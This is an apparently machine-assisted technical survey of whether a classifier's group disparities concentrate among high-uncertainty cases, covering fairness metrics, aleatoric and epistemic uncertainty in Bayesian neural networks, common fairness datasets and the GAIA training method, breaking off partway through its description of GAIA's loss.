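# Using predictive uncertainty to find where a classifier's group disparities concentrate

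## Group disparities and how to test where they concentrate

A classifier sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants into those who will probably repay and those who probably will not. Even when its overall accuracy is good, it can make more mistakes, or different kinds of mistakes, for one group of people than for another. Some researchers in algorithmic fairness have proposed that these differences gather among the cases where the model's uncertainty is high. If so, developers could estimate the uncertainty for each case, look for unfair errors where it is high, and focus training on those cases. Studies that have tested this disagree, partly because "gather" can mean two things.

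### Measuring a disparity

The protected attribute is the characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex or race. Suppose a hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. A case is positive if the applicant would repay, and a positive prediction means approval.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 540 | 320 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 60 | 80 |
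| Would default, approved (false positives) | 48 | 135 |
| Would default, refused (true negatives) | 352 | 465 |

The classifier approves 540 of the 600 people in group A who would repay, a true positive rate of 0.90, and 320 of the 400 in group B, a rate of 0.80. The gap in true positive rate is therefore 0.10. The false negative rate is one minus the true positive rate (0.10 in group A and 0.20 in group B), so its gap is always the same size. The classifier also approves 48 of the 400 people in group A who would default, a false positive rate of 0.12, and 135 of the 600 in group B, a rate of 0.225, which is a gap of 0.105.

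The average odds difference combines these gaps. Tahir, Cheng and Liu (2023), in *Fairness through Aleatoric Uncertainty*, define it as

$$\text{AOD}=\frac{|\text{TPR}_A-\text{TPR}_B|+|\text{FPR}_A-\text{FPR}_B|}{2}$$

which comes to about 0.103 for the lender. The absolute values matter here. Group A's true positive rate is higher by 0.10 and its false positive rate is lower by 0.105, so a plain average of the signed differences would come out close to zero and hide both.

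The statistical parity difference compares approval rates without accounting for who would repay. The lender approves 588 people in group A and 455 in group B, a difference of 0.133. If it matched group B's error rates to group A's, it would approve 432 people in group B, and the statistical parity difference would grow to 0.156, because fewer people in group B than in group A would repay. A claim that a model became "fairer" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which rate it refers to.

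The type of error that causes harm depends on what a positive prediction leads to. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that predicts which students at an Ontario college will succeed. A false positive in that system is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts because the student was predicted to succeed. In a system that predicts reoffending, a false positive is a person marked as dangerous who would not have reoffended.

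### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty that more training data would not remove. In *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) give the example of a fair coin, where watching a million tosses doesn't help someone predict the next one. Similarly, a lender may have two applicants with identical income, job and savings on file, one of whom repays while the other does not. More records with the same fields will not help the lender tell such applicants apart, although adding a new field might. Inputs with high aleatoric uncertainty are called ambiguous data.

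Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data can reduce it. Lee and colleagues point out that it can be higher for one group than for another. For example, a bank that has seldom lent to a group has few records of how its members repay loans. It continues to have few because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, so it gives many predictions for one input. These predictions can be used to estimate each kind of uncertainty separately.

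### The hypothesis and its test

Tahir and colleagues hypothesized that a classifier is both more accurate and fairer on cases with low aleatoric uncertainty, and they based a training method, GAIA, on this idea. They reason that people who face ambiguous information fall back on past experience, which may reflect historical inequalities, and that a model given ambiguous information similarly relies on biased patterns in its data.

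They also argue that where a classifier makes no mistakes, both groups have a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, so neither rate can differ between groups, though statistical parity still can. This is correct, but it implies small gaps among confident cases only if each group separately has few errors there. Suppose the false positive rate among confident cases is 0.05 overall, and group B supplies a tenth of the negative cases. Group B's false positive rate could then be as high as 0.50 if group A had no false positives.

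Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021), in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, had earlier tied fairness to epistemic uncertainty. They identify this uncertainty by a disagreement region, the set of inputs to which equally accurate models give different labels. In their example, two classifiers are each 80% accurate but disagree on 29% of the data. The false positive rates of the two groups differ by 32 percentage points under one classifier and by 25 points in the opposite direction under the other, so an arbitrary choice between the classifiers determines which group has the higher rate. Ali and colleagues want developers to equalise error rates inside the disagreement region and leave alone the errors outside it, which they attribute to noise in the data. That attribution assumes a rich enough family of models, because models from a family that is too simple can all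 make a mistake that a better model would avoid.

So the two teams would look for unfairness in different places, and the researcher has to specify which uncertainty a test uses. The procedure is otherwise the same. The researcher computes an uncertainty for each test case held out from training, then divides the cases at the same threshold for both groups. The false positive rate is calculated only from cases whose true label is negative. The researcher computes this rate for each group in the confident part and in the uncertain part, then compares the gap between the groups in the two parts.

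The lender shows what can come out. Group A has 80% of its negative cases in the confident part, where the false positive rate is 0.05, and 20% in the uncertain part, where it is 0.40. Group B has the same rates in both parts, but its negative cases divide evenly:

$$\text{Group A: } 0.80\times0.05+0.20\times0.40=0.12$$
$$\text{Group B: } 0.50\times0.05+0.50\times0.40=0.225$$

The overall gap in false positive rate is 0.105, but there is no gap within either part. The overall gap arises entirely because group B falls in the uncertain part more often.

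In another version of the lender example, each group is split evenly between the confident and uncertain parts, and both groups have a false positive rate of 0.05 in the confident part. In the uncertain part, the rate is 0.19 for group A and 0.40 for group B. The overall rates are again 0.12 and 0.225. This time there is a gap of 0.21 within the uncertain part, so the classifier treats people with equally uncertain predictions differently according to their group.

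People who write that disparities "concentrate" in uncertain cases can mean either of these patterns. A simple identity separates them. Write $w_{g,k}$ for the share of group $g$'s negative cases that lie in part $k$, $r_{g,k}$ for the false positive rate there, and a bar for the average over the two groups:

$$\text{FPR}_B-\text{FPR}_A=\sum_k \bar w_k\,(r_{B,k}-r_{A,k})+\sum_k \bar r_k\,(w_{B,k}-w_{A,k})$$

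The left sum measures gaps between the groups within each part, and the right sum measures the effect of one group's greater exposure to uncertainty. In the original example, the left sum is 0 and the right sum is 0.105, and the altered example swaps these values. Real data will usually show some of each. A gap within the uncertain part calls for a change in how the classifier decides there, while unequal exposure calls for better information about group B (more records if the uncertainty is epistemic, more informative records if it is aleatoric).

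Some studies instead use filtering, dropping the most uncertain cases and measuring the gap among the rest. *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* (2023) scales uncertainty from 0 to 100 and treats a gap that shrinks under filtering as a sign of fairer uncertainty estimates. Tahir and colleagues filtered the Adult and German Credit data the same way, and accuracy rose and the error-rate gap shrank as they removed more cases. This partly supports the hypothesis, but filtering cannot distinguish the two patterns, because dropping the uncertain part reduces the gap in false positive rate from 0.105 to zero in both versions of the lender. It also removes half of group B's negative cases, and those people still need a decision.

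A difference in uncertainty between groups does not guarantee a difference in errors. *Uncertainty-based Fairness Measures* (2023) describes an artificial dataset on which a Bayesian neural network had much higher uncertainty for one group, while its error-based fairness measures stayed within the usual tolerance. On another artificial dataset, the groups had similar uncertainty but clear error disparities.

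### Sampling error in small subsets

Dividing test data by group, true label and uncertainty leaves few cases in each cell. In the original example, group A has only 80 uncertain negative cases, against 300 for group B. A rate $p$ measured on $n$ cases has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the squared errors of the two groups add, so the gap in false positive rate among uncertain cases has a standard error of about 0.06. Its 95% interval is roughly ±0.12, so an observed gap of zero would be compatible with a true gap of 0.10. The overall gap is estimated much more precisely, at 0.105 ± 0.05. The test is less precise among uncertain cases, where the hypothesis predicts the gap, because there are fewer of them and because error rates near one half vary most from sample to sample.

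Several works from 2026 attach intervals to such figures. McConvey and colleagues used the bootstrap, resampling their evaluation data 5,000 times, recomputing every rate and keeping the middle 95% of the results. For the 42 students of unknown gender, the original model's false positive rate was 0.125 (three students out of 24), with an interval from 0.00 to 0.27, and its true positive rate was 0.667, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.88. The bootstrap can also mislead in groups this small. One of the adjustments they tried classified all 18 successful students correctly, and the interval for its true positive rate ran from 1.00 to 1.00 because resampling data without errors cannot produce an error.

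*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) presents a method that handles small numbers better, which Ferrara first published with four co-authors in 2025. It uses four counts, the positive and negative predictions inside and outside the group. If every count is at least 30, the method uses the standard normal approximation. Otherwise it starts with a flat prior over the four probabilities, updates it with the counts, draws many plausible sets of probabilities and takes the middle 95% of the resulting gaps. Ferrara also calculates when a group is too small for the test to detect any statistical parity difference. If half of the population receives a negative prediction, at least 9 members of a group of 10 must receive one before the test detects a disadvantage. If 90% of the population does, the group needs at least 35 members, all with negative predictions.

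*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses Ferrara's intervals to define a "significant excess", which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. The lender's overall gap of 0.105 has an excess of about 0.06. The paper also audits ordinary classifiers on many small subgroups, which combine attributes such as race, sex and age, and compares each subgroup with everyone else. The audit found statistically significant gaps in true positive rate for an average of 61.4 of 220.7 subgroups on Adult, 27.3 of 35 on COMPAS and 0.3 of 31.1 on German Credit, over ten splits of the data. The German Credit result is weak evidence of equal treatment, because a test set of 500 people can easily miss real gaps in small subgroups. Grouping by sex alone gives larger groups, but dividing them by uncertainty soon makes them small again.

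These intervals treat the trained classifier as fixed. Retraining on a different sample would change the gaps further, so Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026), in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, refit the model on each bootstrap sample. They used COMPAS data, in which some combinations of race and sex contain only two people, and fitted models with various limits on the influence of race, sex and age. The intervals were so wide that those for a model with a strict limit overlapped those for a model with a much looser one, although the point estimates were far apart.

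### The datasets

Much of the evidence on group disparities comes from a few public datasets. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed fairness papers from 2014 to mid-2021 and counted 118 uses of Adult, 81 of COMPAS, 35 of German Credit and 16 of CelebA. They doubt that the three most popular datasets make good general benchmarks, citing contrived prediction tasks, coding mistakes and old, noisy data.

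The Adult dataset contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US Current Population Survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and about a quarter of the people in the dataset do. According to *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of fairness methods, most studies use Adult to compare men and women.

German Credit describes 1,000 credit applicants at a German bank, 70% of whom count as good risks. Fabris and colleagues warn that nobody can reliably recover an applicant's sex from these records. Tahir and colleagues, like many others, still use sex as the protected attribute, so their German Credit results may not describe a difference between men and women.

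The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. It contains the demographics and criminal records of defendants whom the tool scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 (*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, 2021). The usual task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. The number of defendants depends on the version of the dataset and how it was cleaned. Panero and colleagues use 5,855, while *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses 4,966.

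CelebA is a set of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, with labels for attributes such as gender, age, hair type and attractiveness.

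## How Bayesian neural networks estimate uncertainty

Separating confident test cases from uncertain ones requires an uncertainty value for each case. Tahir and colleagues get these values from a Bayesian neural network, as do Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues in *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure* (2023). Both teams train their networks with Bayes by Backprop, a method that Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues introduced in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015).

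### From one network to many

An ordinary neural network passes a person's data through layers of simple calculations that depend on adjustable numbers called weights. In a two-class task, the output is a probability $p$ that the case is positive. Training looks for the single set of weights that makes the recorded labels most probable. It discards other sets, even though some may fit those labels almost as well and give a different answer for a new person.

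A Bayesian network keeps them, each in proportion to its plausibility. It starts from a prior, $P(w)$, which is a distribution over the weights $w$ before training. A common prior is a normal distribution centred on zero, so that small weights count as more plausible than large ones. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the training data $D$ to give the posterior:

$$P(w\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid w)\,P(w)}{P(D)},\qquad P(D)=\int P(D\mid w)\,P(w)\,dw$$

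The likelihood $P(D\mid w)$ measures how well a set of weights fits the labels. To predict for a new applicant, one would average the predictions of all possible networks, weighting each by its posterior probability.

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size, because $P(D)$ is an integral over every possible setting of the weights and has no closed-form solution. Even a small network with 10 inputs, one layer of 50 units and one output has 601 weights, counting biases, so trying just ten values for each would mean evaluating $10^{601}$ networks.

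Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, $q(w\mid\theta)$, and adjusts its parameters $\theta$ until it lies as close to the posterior as it can. Blundell and colleagues give each weight its own normal distribution with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, so training has to find two numbers per weight instead of one. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under $q$ of the log ratio between the two densities, which is zero only if the distributions are the same. This divergence still involves $P(D)$, but $P(D)$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the search can ignore it. What remains to maximise is the evidence lower bound:

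$$\text{ELBO}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log P(D\mid w)\right]-\text{KL}\left[q(w\mid\theta)\,\|\,P(w)\right]$$

"Evidence" is another name for $P(D)$. The log evidence equals the ELBO plus the divergence between $q$ and the posterior. A divergence is never negative, so the ELBO can't exceed the log evidence. Because the log evidence doesn't depend on $q$, raising the ELBO brings $q$ closer to the posterior. The ELBO's first term rewards weights that fit the labels, and the second penalises $q$ for differing from the prior. With few training cases, the second term has more influence and $q$ stays wide. As the number of cases increases, the first term grows and $q$ usually narrows.

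Bayes by Backprop maximises the ELBO by repeating four steps:

1. Draw a random number $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution for each weight.
2. Set the weight to $w=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$, with $\sigma=\log(1+e^{\rho})$, which is positive for any value of $\rho$.
3. Run a batch of training cases through the network with these weights and estimate the ELBO.
4. Adjust every $\mu$ and $\rho$ slightly in the direction that raises it.

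If a weight has $\mu=0.8$ and $\sigma=0.1$, a draw of $\varepsilon=-1.2$ sets it to 0.68 for that round, and a new draw changes it in the next. All the randomness is in $\varepsilon$, so $w$ is an ordinary function of $\mu$ and $\rho$. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight affects the error, therefore works much as it does in any other network.

After training, the researcher draws $M$ sets of weights from $q$ and runs the applicant's data through each. This gives $M$ probabilities, $p_1,\dots,p_M$. Their mean, $\bar p$, is the prediction, and the uncertainty estimates come from how the individual values lie around it. (Averaging can itself change the disparities between groups, which a later section takes up.)

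How widely the values scatter depends partly on choices that have little to do with the applicant. Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, trained Bayesian networks to recognise images and drew 500 networks for each prediction. Raina multiplied the KL term by 0.1, which has the same effect on the optimum as counting every training case ten times, and so tends to make the networks agree more. In one set of experiments, Raina also multiplied the final layer's standard deviations by 100 at prediction time to get more variation. These choices are reasonable for ranking inputs, but they mean that a particular level of epistemic uncertainty, say 0.05, has no fixed meaning across studies. The approximation also affects the scatter, because independent normal distributions can't represent two weights that compensate for each other, and the resulting $q$ is often narrower than the true posterior.

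### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

Two other ways to get a list of predictions for one input are easier to program. A deep ensemble consists of several ordinary networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step, and Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time, so repeated runs on the same input give different answers.

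Both methods approximate a Bayesian network without requiring the researcher to write down a prior or fit a distribution to each weight, and the formulas below apply to their outputs unchanged. Ensembles take a lot of computation to train. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) say that ensembles usually contain five to ten networks and warn that such a small sample will miss some plausible predictions, which distorts the epistemic estimate in particular.

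### Splitting the uncertainty in two

The most common split uses entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an outcome is. For a two-class task,

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at $p=0.5$. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the mean prediction, and it divides as follows:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

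The aleatoric term is the expected entropy, the average uncertainty in the individual sampled networks' predictions. The epistemic term, $I$, is the mutual information between the label and the weights. It measures how much one would expect to learn from this person's true label about which network is right. If all the networks assign the same probabilities, the label provides no evidence for one over another, so $I$ is zero.

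The second split uses variance. A label that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance $p(1-p)$, and

$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m p_m(1-p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m (p_m-\bar p)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Expanding both terms on the right confirms the equation. The mean of $p_m^2$ cancels, leaving $\bar p-\bar p^2$.

Kuzucu and colleagues use the variance split. Tahir and colleagues take the aleatoric term from the entropy split and the epistemic term from the variance split. Mixing the splits is harmless if each term is used only to rank people, but the two terms are on different scales, and their sum isn't the total uncertainty under either split.

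Two loan applicants might each have a mean prediction of 0.5. For the first, every sampled network predicts 0.5. For the second, half predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9.

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Aleatoric (expected entropy) | 1 bit | 0.469 bits |
| Epistemic (mutual information) | 0 bits | 0.531 bits |
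| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Aleatoric (mean of $p(1-p)$) | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Epistemic (variance of $p$) | 0 | 0.16 |

An ordinary classifier that gave both applicants 0.5 would not show how they differ. In the Bayesian network, every sample gives the first applicant a probability of about 0.5, while for the second, some samples give a fairly high probability and others a fairly low one. More loan records might resolve the second case but, by these estimates, wouldn't help with the first. Both ways of splitting the uncertainty lead to this conclusion, although the share of the second applicant's uncertainty that comes from disagreement between samples is 53% by entropy and 64% by variance.

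### When the networks nearly agree

The contrast in the table depends on there being a good deal of disagreement to find. Rearranging the variance split gives

$$\text{aleatoric}=\tfrac14-\left(\bar p-\tfrac12\right)^2-\text{epistemic}$$

If the epistemic term is tiny for everyone, ranking people by aleatoric uncertainty is practically the same as ranking them by how close their mean prediction is to 0.5. Suppose the sampled predictions for each person have a standard deviation of at most 0.02, so the epistemic variance is at most 0.0004. Two people with mean predictions around 0.30 can then be ordered differently by the two rankings only if their means differ by less than about 0.001. The entropy split behaves the same way, since $H(\bar p)$ also falls steadily as $\bar p$ moves away from 0.5.

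An ordinary classifier can also rank people by aleatoric uncertainty if it is well calibrated, meaning that among the people to whom it gives a probability of 0.7, about 70% turn out positive. So when a fairness study finds that disparities concentrate where aleatoric uncertainty is high, it may have found only that they concentrate near the decision threshold. To show that a Bayesian network adds something, the study would have to compare its results with those from an ordinary classifier's probabilities. Aleatoric uncertainty corresponds to closeness to the threshold only when there are two classes. With more classes, it depends on the whole set of class probabilities.

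Small epistemic estimates seem to be common. Wimmer and colleagues found very low values in most of their image experiments, even after they shrank the images to 3×3 pixels and accuracy collapsed. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026), a study of models that label the regions of an image, cites earlier findings that epistemic uncertainty can vanish as networks grow, so that total uncertainty increasingly tracks aleatoric uncertainty.

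A low estimate may mean only that the sampled networks are too similar, so it doesn't prove that the right model is known. But it does limit how much the samples can add. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared many uncertainty methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It scored each method by the probability that a network's wrong answer received a higher uncertainty than a right one. Most methods scored within 0.014 of an ordinary network, and the clearest exceptions were two that learn a distribution over the class probabilities directly. The section on withholding or changing uncertain decisions covers how stable and well calibrated the estimates are on fairness datasets.

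### Can the two kinds be told apart?

Wimmer and colleagues accept the algebra of the entropy split but doubt that its terms measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If a model has no information about an applicant and gives equal weight to every probability of repayment from 0 to 1, all of its uncertainty should be epistemic. The entropy split assigns 0.72 bits to the aleatoric term and only 0.28 to the epistemic one. The variance split does little better, with 0.167 aleatoric and 0.083 epistemic. Mutual information, the epistemic term in the entropy split, reaches its maximum of 1 bit only when half the weight is at exactly 0 and half at exactly 1. That distribution already treats the outcome as certain and leaves open only which outcome it will be. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

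They also object that mutual information changes when the predictions shift but their spread stays the same. If half the networks predict 0.4 and half 0.6, the mutual information is 0.029 bits. If half predict 0.8 and half 1.0, it is 0.108 bits, nearly four times as much, although the variance of $p$ is 0.01 in both cases. It is less clear that this is a fault, because a label tells you more when half the networks assign one answer zero probability.

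The more serious problem is that the aleatoric term is an average of the networks' guesses. If the second applicant's true chance of repaying is 0.5, the true aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit, and the estimate of 0.469 is less than half of it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that expected entropy estimates the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and that this estimate can be badly wrong when data is limited. The paper demonstrates this in models simple enough to calculate exactly, where the errors shrank as the number of observations rose from 1 to 1,000.

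They would still use mutual information to choose which cases to label next, where it works well. They suggest this is because, in their examples, it was a better guide to how much the next label would teach the model about its parameters than to how much uncertainty would eventually disappear. That defence doesn't cover using it to find out whether a group's errors come from ambiguous data.

The two kinds of uncertainty can also be confused when all the models are too simple and share a mistake, because their agreement keeps the epistemic estimate low. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate both estimates together, notes that typical ensembles count this error as aleatoric, and answers critics by arguing that the problem disappears once the models are flexible enough. That is a reasonable reply, but a researcher with a few hundred records may not be able to fit such a model reliably.

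Much of the experimental dispute concerns how strongly aleatoric and epistemic estimates correlate. Mucsányi and colleagues applied the entropy split to twelve methods on ImageNet and found a rank correlation between the two estimates of 0.78 to 0.99 for every method. Some correlation is inevitable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but they estimated that this explains a correlation of no more than 0.45 and concluded that the split fails in practice.

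De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reply that correlation between the two estimates doesn't by itself show that disentanglement has failed. If hard images are both ambiguous and rare, good estimates should be correlated. They propose changing one kind of uncertainty at a time and checking which estimate changes. In one experiment they trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change only epistemic uncertainty. In the other they shuffled a growing share of the labels, which should change mainly aleatoric uncertainty.

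On ImageNet, an ensemble with the entropy split passed half of this test. Its epistemic estimate followed the amount of data and hardly responded to label noise (an absolute correlation of 0.015, where 0 is ideal). Its aleatoric estimate followed the label noise, but it also followed the amount of data, with a correlation of 0.947. De Jong and colleagues also tried a third split, which the introduction *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes alongside the entropy split. In this third split, the network outputs a mean and a variance for each class's score before turning the scores into probabilities. The average of the variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part. On four smaller datasets, the third split did worse than the entropy split with every type of network they tried.

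So the defence is strongest for the epistemic estimate, but the hypothesis of Tahir and colleagues concerns the aleatoric one. If the aleatoric estimate changes with the amount of data, a group with few records could look more or less ambiguous than it is, and the direction is hard to predict. Wimmer and colleagues found that the estimate fell as the training set grew in three of four comparisons. De Jong and colleagues found that it usually rose in networks they trained from scratch, with more passes when there was less data, but fell when they started from networks already trained on other images. Their experiments also measure averages over whole datasets, and they caution that passing such a test wouldn't guarantee a correct split between the two kinds of uncertainty for an individual, which sorting people by uncertainty requires.

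The choice of method also matters, but the evidence on which is best is unsettled. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro (2022) reported that Flipout, another way to train a Bayesian network by variational inference, produced no epistemic uncertainty, and that ensembles separated the two kinds of uncertainty best. In later experiments by de Jong and colleagues, Flipout had the lowest average error of the four methods compared on the smaller datasets.

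Two studies from 2026 compare the estimates with closer approximations of the true uncertainty. One of them, *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026), used images that many people had labelled and took the spread of their answers as an approximation of the true label probabilities. It treated a model's epistemic uncertainty as its regret, the error it makes beyond that of the best possible predictor. On CIFAR-10H, where about fifty people labelled each of 10,000 small images, the true aleatoric and epistemic values had a correlation of 0.87. This supports de Jong and colleagues' view that a high correlation between the estimates may be accurate.

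But it also means that such data can't show whether separate estimates are useful. Paplhám and colleagues found two datasets where ranking the images by total error gave a clearly different order from ranking them by regret, so a good split could have helped. They tested how well each method could choose which images to leave unanswered when the aim was to limit both kinds of error. Compared with a method's best single estimate, the best combination of its two estimates closed a median, across methods, of only 4% of the gap to the ideal on one dataset and 9% on the other.

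In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) used tabular data, which is closer to loan files than photographs are. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets but generated the outcomes from known formulas with known noise, so they could calculate the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Across 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. The two estimates were less entangled than earlier work had suggested when epistemic uncertainty was defined as the spread of plausible answers. For an ordinary ensemble of networks, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.36, slightly below the correlation of 0.42 between the true values.

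That is the most encouraging result for using the split on tabular data, but the outcomes were continuous quantities rather than classes, and the 17 methods did not include Bayes by Backprop. Most of the methods also missed errors that all of a model's plausible versions shared, because they measure disagreement among those versions.

These results make it reasonable to treat the two estimates as rough rankings, better on some data than on others, but not to treat a person's aleatoric estimate as the amount of uncertainty that more data couldn't remove.

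### Aleatoric uncertainty depends on the features and the labels

Even a perfect estimate of aleatoric uncertainty depends on which fields the data include, since a new field can distinguish applicants whose files used to look the same. Suppose that half of the applicants with a certain loan file repay, so each has 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty. The lender then adds rent payment records, which split these applicants into two equal sets with repayment rates of 90% and 10%. Each applicant's aleatoric uncertainty falls to 0.469 bits, though no applicant has changed. If the lender can get rent records more often for one group than for another, the second group will look more ambiguous because more of its records are missing.

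A human reviewer may still do better than the model when aleatoric uncertainty is high. De Jong and colleagues point out that people who use a decision system often have information that the model lacks.

A Bayesian neural network estimates uncertainty about the recorded label, which may differ from what the label is supposed to measure. Tahir and colleagues note that researchers conventionally assume the recorded labels are correct, and Kuzucu and colleagues name biased labelling among the problems of real data.

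A company might train a model on a manager's past ratings to predict who would do well after promotion. Among people with a certain record, 80% in each group would do well, but the manager rates group A accurately and marks everyone in group B as unsuitable. If the model's inputs reveal the group, directly or through something correlated with it, every sampled network will learn a probability near 0.8 for group A and near 0 for group B. The aleatoric uncertainty is then about 0.72 bits for group A and near 0 for group B. The epistemic uncertainty is low for both, and more ratings from the same manager would lower it further. A search for unfairness among the uncertain cases would therefore lead to group A, although the people the manager treated unfairly are all in group B, where the model is confident. The model's predictions for group B would also match the manager's ratings, so they wouldn't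 be counted as errors.

Less consistent bias is more visible in the aleatoric uncertainty. If the manager randomly marked down only three in eight of the suitable people in group B, half of group B would have positive ratings and the group's aleatoric uncertainty would rise to 1 bit.

The consistent bias can also look like ambiguity if the inputs don't reveal a person's group. If half the people with this record are in each group, 40% of them have positive ratings. A model that can't distinguish the groups therefore has an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.97 bits for all of them. The ratings haven't changed, so whether their bias appears as confidence or as ambiguity depends on which columns the company gave the model.

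## GAIA: training for fairness where the data are ambiguous

The hypothesis that unfairness is concentrated among ambiguous cases suggests training a classifier for fairness on those cases and for accuracy on clear ones. Training can't make the classifier very accurate on ambiguous cases anyway, and an accurate classifier should already be fair on clear ones. Tahir and colleagues built GAIA (Guided Algorithm for Integrating Aleatory) on this reasoning. A BNN trained on resampled data estimates how ambiguous each training case is. A second classifier, which makes the actual predictions, then trains with a loss that depends on those estimates.

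### Resampling the training data

A neural network usually trains on mini-batches, which are small random samples of the training data. Tahir and colleagues worry that a BNN will exploit imbalances in those samples. If almost every transaction in a fraud dataset is honest, a network can do well by labeling them all honest. If men in the data earn more than women, it can use sex, or a feature correlated with sex, as a shortcut for predicting income. The uncertainty estimates would then partly reflect the shortcut.

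They tried two remedies, Label Shift and Attribute Label Shift. Label Shift draws a random number $p$ between 0 and 1 for each mini-batch and samples cases so that about a share $p$ of them are positive. One batch might be 80% positive and the next 30%, so the network gains nothing by always guessing the more common label. Attribute Label Shift also draws a second random number for the share of the batch that comes from the protected group, and multiplies each case's two selection probabilities.

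The second remedy is meant to vary the correlation between the protected attribute and the label, so that the network can learn to distinguish features that matter from features that merely accompany group membership. The printed formula changes less than intended, because it multiplies a factor for each case's group by a factor for its label to get the selection probability, and this leaves the odds ratio between group and label unchanged.

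In the lender example from the first section, 600 of 1,000 people in group A would repay, against 400 of 1,000 in group B, so the odds of repayment are 2.25 times as high in group A. If a batch favours positive cases by 0.8 to 0.2 and group B by 0.7 to 0.3, about 86% of its group A cases and 73% of its group B cases will be people who would repay. The difference has shrunk from 20 points to 13, but the odds are still 2.25 times as high in group A, and they will be in every other batch too, apart from sampling noise. Breaking the link between group and repayment would take a separate weight for each combination of group and label, as in Reweighing, one of the older methods that Tahir and colleagues use for comparison.

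### The weight and the loss

For tabular data, the BNN has three hidden layers, and its expected entropy for each case is used as the aleatoric uncertainty $u$. The second classifier is a logistic regression that takes $u$ and the person's features as inputs. For photographs, both models use ResNet-18, a standard image network. The BNN estimates uncertainty for the same cases it trained on, so it will underestimate the uncertainty of any cases whose labels it has memorised.

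A weight between 0 and 1 then decides how much each case counts towards accuracy:

$$\beta(u)=\left(\frac{u-u_{\min}}{u_{\max}-u_{\min}}\right)^{k}$$

The developer chooses all three constants. The first two set the scale, and $k$ shifts the balance between accuracy and fairness. The loss for a single case is its cross-entropy $\ell_i$, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the recorded label. For a set of cases $S$ and weights $w$, the weighted loss is

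$$L_{CE}(S,w)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}w_i\,\ell_i$$

and the second classifier minimises

$$L=L_{CE}(S,\beta)+\left|L_{CE}(S_0,1-\beta)-L_{CE}(S_1,1-\beta)\right|$$

where $S_0$ and $S_1$ are the cases from the two groups. The left term rewards accuracy, and the right term penalises a difference in average loss between the groups.

Suppose a clear case has 0.1 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and an ambiguous one has 0.9 bits, with $u_{\min}=0$, $u_{\max}=1$ and $k=1$. To isolate the effect of the weights, suppose also that the second classifier currently gives the recorded label a probability of 0.7 in both cases, so both have a cross-entropy of 0.357.

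| | Clear case | Ambiguous case |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on accuracy, $\beta$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weighted loss in the accuracy term | 0.036 | 0.321 |
| Weight on fairness, $1-\beta$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
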